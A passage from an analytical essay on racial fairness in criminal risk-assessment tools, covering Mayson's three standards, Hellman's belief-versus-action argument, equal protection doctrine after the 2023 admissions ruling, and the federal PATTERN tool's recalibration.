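| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here means the person would go free under the single cutoff. Because the number of detentions is fixed, each low-risk person detained takes the place of someone with a higher risk. Mayson cites this study but combines two separate results, the 7% increase in crime under equal false-positive rates and the 17% of detainees who are low-risk under equal detention rates.

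More recent results suggest that the loss in performance from reducing disparities varies widely. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports a search for the least discriminatory model among those within 1% of the best score on the training objective. The largest gap in error rates between any two subgroups fell to 5%. Designers may therefore be able to reduce disparities considerably by choosing among models that perform almost equally well, without setting a separate cutoff for each race. But the tradeoff with predictive parity remains if base rates differ.

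A worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows this tradeoff. Lowering one group's cutoff equalized the error rates and reduced overall accuracy only from 75.1% to 72.9%, but the share of correct flags in that group fell from 68.5% to 53.9%. The same work cites a 2021 study of criminal justice, education and housing programs in which the loss from such adjustments was usually small.

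Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object to how these studies measure lost accuracy. They argue that new arrests reflect biased policing, so a tool that predicts arrests less accurately may predict crime just as well or even better. They cite Mayson's appendix as an example of the view they reject. They also dispute her comparison of prediction to a mirror, finding that models like COMPAS amplify the racial bias in the data they use.

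Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument is a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as 7%. But if arrest records cannot be used to measure the harm a fairness constraint causes, they cannot be used to rule out harm either. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves say that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, which is also why Mayson doubts that anyone can adjust for distortion correctly.

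Parity can harm every group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider a diabetes test that benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. Testing the same share of each racial group would require cutoffs of about 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, so some white patients would be tested unnecessarily and some Asian patients who would benefit from the test would not get it. The comparison with detention is imperfect, because detention is not meant to benefit the person detained. A higher cutoff for black defendants helps those who go free as a result but increases the risk to potential victims.

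### Belief and action

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman defends comparing errors by distinguishing what a score gives people reason to believe from what they should do about it. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because a wrongful conviction is a much worse mistake than a wrongful award of damages. Predictive parity ensures that a score justifies the same belief about members of each group. Hellman thinks fairness usually concerns action, so she considers predictive parity the wrong test of fairness.

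Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, because this ratio reflects how a rule weighs the two errors. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction. If courts convicted white defendants only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt but black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, the two groups' ratios would differ. COMPAS fails this test, with ratios of 1.5 for black defendants and 0.8 for white defendants. Hellman sometimes describes her measure as a ratio of error rates rather than error counts, but COMPAS fails that version too, with ratios of 1.6 and 0.5.

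Hellman accepts that unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives do not prove unfairness, because they can arise even when the same standard applies to everyone. In the invented population above, a single 15% cutoff produces 53 false positives and three false negatives in the black group, and 23 and seven in the white group. She therefore treats unequal ratios as a warning sign of unfairness.

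First, the underlying data may be biased, and the unequal ratios are a reason to spend more on checking and improving the data. Second, even accurate data may compound an earlier injustice. If people who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them penalizes them for a wrong that someone else committed. Bad schools raise the same problem if leaving school early predicts reoffending.

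Hellman also argues that a benefit to other members of a group cannot make up for unfairness to the people the tool scores. She gives the example of an exam that wrongly gives low grades to well-prepared men. This may help unprepared men who never took the exam, since they face less competition for jobs, but it does not make the exam fair to the men who took it. She directs this argument at the law professor Aziz Huq, but it also applies to Mayson's appendix, which combines harm to crime victims with harm to the juveniles who were scored. If one counts only the juveniles with false positives, the black group has the smaller burden, 86 compared with 96.

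Mayson, who had read Hellman's article before publication, accepts the distinction between belief and action but argues that risk-assessment tools deal with belief. The tools estimate what will happen if nothing changes, and policymakers decide how to respond. She acknowledges that different standards might be appropriate for an algorithm that directly allocates something, such as loans or housing.

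This answer is convincing for a score such as 20%, but less so for a label such as "high risk." Someone has to decide where "high" begins, which means weighing false alarms against missed crimes, and if a court detains everyone with the label, the cutoff determines who is detained. Even so, Mayson and Hellman agree on much of the practical question. Hellman also rejects separate cutoffs by race, on legal grounds, and would rather make tools more accurate and false positives less harmful.

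### Mayson's three standards

Mayson wants tools to meet three standards: a single-threshold rule, predictive parity and an equal AUC for each racial group. She expects that designers may have to take race into account to meet them.

Comparing AUCs guards against a form of discrimination that the other two standards can miss. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine two groups that both have a 20% base rate and an official who wants to release every white defendant. The official sorts black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, gives every white defendant a score of 20%, and detains anyone above 30%. The scores are accurate on average and the cutoff is the same for everyone, but only black defendants are detained. Comparing AUCs exposes the problem because the white scores do not rank anyone. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that even perfect risk estimates could have different AUCs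 if risk is distributed differently in each group.

Mayson says that a single threshold and predictive parity are compatible even when base rates differ. Chouldechova's distinction between calibration and predictive parity implies that this is true of scores but not, in general, of flags. In the table of cutoffs above, 23% of white people and 24% of black people flagged at the same 15% cutoff are arrested again, and the gap could be much wider in other populations. Benger and Ligett's *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) provides a method that restores parity, but it uses a separate decision rule for each group and sometimes decides at random, so it gives up the single threshold. Mayson acknowledges the conflict in a footnote and asks for predictive parity only as far as a single threshold allows.

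Predictive parity requires that the same score carry the same risk for black and white people, and tools do not achieve it automatically. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tested four types of model for it, and all but gradient boosting failed, including logistic regression.

The economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) criticizes standards like these more broadly in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*. He argues that most definitions of fairness accept the decision-maker's goal and count only departures from it as bias. An employer who promotes whoever will bring in the most profit meets such a definition, even if the algorithm gives women lower scores because they are likely to have children. Kasy would instead ask how decisions affect people's welfare, giving more weight to those who are worse off. A single risk cutoff is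 the best rule for a court that cares only about preventing crime with as little detention as possible, but that does not make the court's goal fair. Mayson partly avoids this criticism because her standards apply only to measuring risk, and she wants to change what the state does with the result.

### Support instead of restraint

Mayson mainly proposes that the default response to high risk should be support, such as help with housing, education, work, medical treatment or a suspended driver's license. She would still allow detention for the few people who pose an acute threat. If a high-risk rating leads to help, a higher false-positive rate for black defendants harms them less. But false negatives then matter more, because people the tool misses receive no help, and COMPAS missed a larger share of white defendants who were arrested again.

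One of her models is a federal reentry court in Philadelphia, where she volunteered as a law clerk. It accepts only people with a medium to high risk of violent reoffending and helps them find housing, jobs and treatment. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the program. The figures come from the court's own annual report, and participants may have been more motivated than nonparticipants.

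Mayson concedes that there is little evidence about which interventions reduce an individual's risk, and argues that this applies to electronic monitoring as well as support. She also warns that promised help may never arrive. Under a policing strategy called focused deterrence, officers are supposed to offer social services to the people most likely to be involved in violence while threatening them with harsher punishment. In practice, she writes, people tend not to receive the services.

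Support can also raise questions of fairness when there is not enough for everyone. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 black and 5,000 white residents. Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, as they do in Boston, so their rides cost more. The plan that got the most additional people to court, 730, gave black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides reduced the number to 710. When the researchers asked 144 Americans to choose among such plans, only 19% chose the one that got the most people to court.

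## What equal protection law allows

Mayson says little about whether these fixes would be legal. The US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause bars states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws," and courts hold the federal government to the same standard. Mayson uses the legal distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact to sort measures of fairness, but she writes that her scheme "does not analyze legal liability." In footnotes, she adds that an equal protection claim must prove disparate treatment and quotes the law professor Sonja Starr, who saw a general consensus that using race as an input would be unconstitutional. She agrees with Aziz Huq that the law gives no useful guidance on which measure of equality to put first.

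Mayson prefers Justice Sonia Sotomayor's view of equal protection to Chief Justice John Roberts's. Roberts wrote in 2007 that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race. Sotomayor answered in a 2014 dissent that judges should apply the Constitution with their eyes open to the effects of past discrimination.

Mayson left a fuller treatment of colorblindness to a companion manuscript, "Algorithmic Fairness and the Myth of Colorblindness," dated January 2019. Mayson (2020) still listed it as a work in progress on her CV, and it does not appear to have been published under that title. Other scholars have therefore made most of the legal argument.

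### Why a blind tool is safer in court

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court considered a verbal test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., that black applicants failed about four times as often as white ones. The department used the test to predict, roughly, who would cope with training. The Court upheld it, ruling that unequal results do not violate equal protection unless the government meant to discriminate. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, the Court added that officials must have acted "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Under these rulings, the racial gap in COMPAS's false-positive rates would not be enough to win an equal protection case.

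Courts apply strict scrutiny to explicit racial classifications, so the government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that its use of race is narrowly tailored to that interest. The test is the same whichever race benefits, and few classifications survive it.

Under these two rules, courts are more likely to strike down a tool that uses race to equalize error rates than a colorblind tool with unequal ones. The colorblind tool is usually lawful. But if a designer equalizes the rates with separate cutoffs, such as 15% for white defendants and 25% for black ones, a white defendant with a 20% risk can show that the tool would have treated him better if he were black, and a court will apply strict scrutiny.

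Citing Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, Mayson says that prediction makes the conflict between anticlassification and antisubordination unusually clear. Supporters of anticlassification object to the separate cutoffs, while supporters of antisubordination object to the colorblind tool. The Supreme Court has increasingly taken the anticlassification view. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, the law otherwise gives programmers little guidance about which data to use.

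The same doctrine threatens Mayson's own proposal to let a tool weigh arrests differently by race. In the New Orleans example, this would raise a white man's score from 20% to 30% because he is white. Accuracy may not be a sufficient defense, even if he does pose a higher risk than a black man with the same record. *Buck v. Davis* (2017) concerned a Texas death penalty case in which a psychologist had testified that black people were statistically more likely to be dangerous. The Court ruled for the defendant because his own lawyer had introduced this testimony, but Roberts also wrote that it would be "patently unconstitutional" for a state to argue that someone was dangerous because of his race. Mayson wants to use race where it corrects an overestimate for black defendants, but a tool that uses race purely for accuracy will sometimes rate black defendants as more dangerous because of their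 race, as the psychologist did.

### Competing readings of the law

Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, argues that constitutional doctrine is "poorly suited" to algorithms, and he criticizes both of its main concepts, intent and classification. A tool can overstate black defendants' risk without anyone intending it, and a rule against classifying by race can block a correction that would help them.

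Huq would instead ask whether a tool places a net burden on a racial minority, taking into account the tool's long-term effects on racial inequality. In the earlier example of separate cutoffs, suppose a flag means detention and most victims are also black. Raising the black group's cutoff then helps the black community if the 40 detentions it avoids would do more harm than the eight crimes it allows. Mayson says Huq's proposals complement her own, because he focuses on how the state distributes coercion and she focuses on how it measures risk.

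An agency could use Huq's test today to choose between two colorblind tools, or to decide not to use one at all. But if the test favored separate cutoffs by race, the agency would still face strict scrutiny for adopting them.

In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warn that courts will probably treat many fairness adjustments as affirmative action. Even before 2023, the Supreme Court had barred universities from giving race a fixed numerical weight. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), it struck down a University of Michigan system that gave minority applicants 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed admission. Algorithms work by assigning numbers, so they can hardly avoid this objection. In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2022), Xiang also argues that using protected traits or their proxies is technically necessary, which makes the conflict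 with the law harder to avoid.

Ho and Xiang think cases about government contracts offer a way to justify adjusting algorithms for race. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that set aside 30% of the value of city contracts for minority-owned businesses, because Richmond had not shown that it was remedying identified discrimination. A government that can show it is doing so may use race, even in numerical form. Ho and Xiang would therefore tie any adjustment to the agency's own responsibility for the disparity.

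The Justice Department's findings about police in Ferguson or Baltimore might support such an adjustment. But a court would want to know how much of the gap in arrests came from discrimination, which Mayson says is usually unknown. Responsibility may also be a problem, because the agency that uses the tool is often not the one that made the arrests.

The law professor Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that scholars who turn to affirmative action cases are wrong to start by assuming that a designer who considers race to prevent bias against black people is discriminating against white people. Kim would first ask whether a particular use of race discriminates against anyone, and apply heightened scrutiny only if it does. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, for example, considered race when it dropped past arrests from its tool, but no defendant's score depended on the defendant's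 own race.

Hellman goes further, arguing that an algorithm can lawfully use race to improve its accuracy. She distinguishes using race to decide how much other facts about a person matter from setting a separate cutoff for each race. This distinction could protect Mayson's New Orleans proposal, because the tool would use race to interpret a man's arrests. But Hellman's argument is riskier than Kim's. Two men with identical records would still receive different scores because of their race, and a judge who takes the anticlassification view may not care at what stage race entered the calculation.

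### After the 2023 admissions ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, found the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, too vague for courts to measure. He also objected that the programs counted race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no end date.

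Much of the ruling's reasoning applies to algorithms, although the case did not concern them. A race-aware risk tool would hold up well against the objection about measurement, since anyone with the data can check its error rates or calibration. It would hold up less well against the other objections, because it would count race against some defendants and treat race as evidence about how an individual will behave. Roberts also criticized the universities' racial categories as imprecise, and risk tools use similar ones.

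Roberts wrote that, outside higher education, the Court had recognized only two interests strong enough to justify race-based government action. One is remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law, which leaves Ho and Xiang's approach open in principle. The other is preventing imminent and serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot. Ordinary crime prediction does not fit easily into either category.

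In *The Myth of Colorblind Fairness*, Okafor describes universities two years later as "scrambling" to preserve diversity by race-neutral means. The question of whether an agency may choose a neutral rule partly for its racial effects matters as much for risk tools as for university admissions. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court allowed a selective Virginia high school to reserve places for top students from every middle school, although the share of offers going to Asian American applicants fell. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting. By the same reasoning, a court might allow a state to choose between two colorblind tools by picking the one with less racially unequal results.

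Federal policy turned against both disparate impact claims and race-conscious remedies in 2025. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. In July, the Justice Department warned recipients of federal money that neutral criteria could be unlawful if chosen as substitutes for race. In December, it removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers those recipients, including many police departments and courts. Private plaintiffs already could not sue under those regulations, but the department had been able to use them against practices that were neutral in form. None of this changes the Constitution, but it makes the federal government less likely to challenge a colorblind tool with unequal results and more likely to challenge an attempt to equalize those results.

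On current doctrine, the fixes fall roughly in this order of legal risk:

| Use of race | Does a person's own race change the result? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a tool's results by race | No | Low |
| Choosing inputs, a target variable or a common cutoff partly for racial effects | No | Fairly low, but higher if the purpose looks like racial balancing |
| Using race in training but not in scoring | No | Unsettled |
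| Using race as an input to make scores more accurate | Yes | High |
| Setting cutoffs by race to equalize error rates | Yes, even when estimated risk is the same | Highest |

Yang and Dobbie's method belongs in the third row. A challenger could still argue under *Feeney* that the designers chose the weights because of their effects on racial groups. The designers could answer that they were removing the influence of race.

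### The federal prison tool

The Justice Department has faced this choice with PATTERN, the tool the Federal Bureau of Prisons uses to estimate whether prisoners will be rearrested or returned to custody after release. PATTERN has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending. Eligible prisoners rated minimum or low risk can earn five extra days of credit toward early release for every 30 days they spend in approved programs. The First Step Act of 2018, which led to the tool's creation, requires the department to reduce any racial disparities "to the greatest extent possible."

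The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* tested whether the same score meant the same risk across racial groups. It found statistically significant differences from white prisoners in 28 of 48 comparisons. On the women's general tool, a score of 35, then the start of medium risk, meant about a 54% chance of reoffending for white women, 44% for black and Hispanic women, and 66% for Native American women.

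Mayson feared that colorblind tools would overestimate black people's risk in this way, and using race as an input would reduce the overestimate. The reviewers calculated that subtracting 6.1 points from black women's scores would align their predictions with white women's, but Native American women's scores would need 15.9 points added. With the present cutoff of 39, a black woman with 42 points would move from medium to low risk and could earn the extra credit, while a Native American woman with 30 points would move from low to medium and lose it. The Native American woman would have strong grounds to sue, even though the change had made her score more accurate.

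PATTERN also shows that the last two rows of the table can be hard to tell apart. Subtracting 6.1 points from every black woman's score has the same effect as raising black women's cutoff from 39 to 45.1. The rows differ in purpose, since the PATTERN adjustment would give women with the same risk the same label, as Mayson wants, whereas the 15% and 25% cutoffs would give people with the same risk different labels. A court that asks only whether the government classified people by race might reject both.

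The 2021 review concluded that building a separate tool for each race would probably make scores more accurate, but warned that including race would raise equal protection concerns that "deserve careful consideration." It quoted researchers who thought the approach legally difficult but "not impossible," and did not predict how a court would rule. The review noted that PATTERN already has separate tools for men and women. Courts, however, apply a less demanding test to sex than to race. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted COMPAS's use of sex because it improved accuracy, although the defendant had argued from due process, not equal protection.

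The department instead changed the cutoffs for everyone, which WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022) had reported it was considering. In April 2022, Attorney General Merrick Garland raised the score at which medium risk begins on both general tools. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), one aim was to reduce racial disparities, and the gaps in eligibility narrowed for every group except Hispanic women, whose gap with white women stayed the same. The change was also relatively safe legally because it applied one rule to all races and took credit away from nobody.

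Using a common cutoff cannot make the same score correspond to the same risk for black and white men, as the National Institute of Justice acknowledged. The agency consulted eight outside experts about this in 2022, including Mayson and Huq. Among men released in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, black men were 0.5 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score, which was not a statistically significant difference. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) reported a gap of 6.6 points for men released in fiscal year 2019. But black men were 4.9 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score on the violent tool. Using race as an input would therefore lower black men's general scores but raise their violent ones.

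The 2024 review still called these differences the agency's "leading concern." It described a plan to obtain reconviction data, which could eventually let PATTERN predict new convictions instead of arrests. The switch resembles Mayson's advice to change the target variable and requires no racial classification, although convictions may also reflect biased policing.

PATTERN's reviewers have since tested a method that uses race only in training. Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, choose the weights on a tool's inputs by minimizing the sum of two terms:

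prediction error + λ × F

F measures how much race still helps to predict reoffending among people with the same score. It is near zero when a score means the same risk in each group. The designer chooses λ, and a higher value puts more weight on equal calibration and less on accuracy. The method needs each person's race to calculate F, but not to score anyone afterward.

Calibration improved, while the overall AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. The largest drop for any group was from 0.77 to 0.75, for Hispanic prisoners. The method can produce perverse weights, such as a lower score for a more serious criminal record, so Hester and colleagues added rules to prevent this. They also warn that forcing perfect calibration would give everyone the same score. Under Kim's reading, the method has a good claim to be lawful because no prisoner's score depends on that prisoner's own race. But the weights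 depend on race, and a prisoner who lost credit because of them could argue intentional discrimination.
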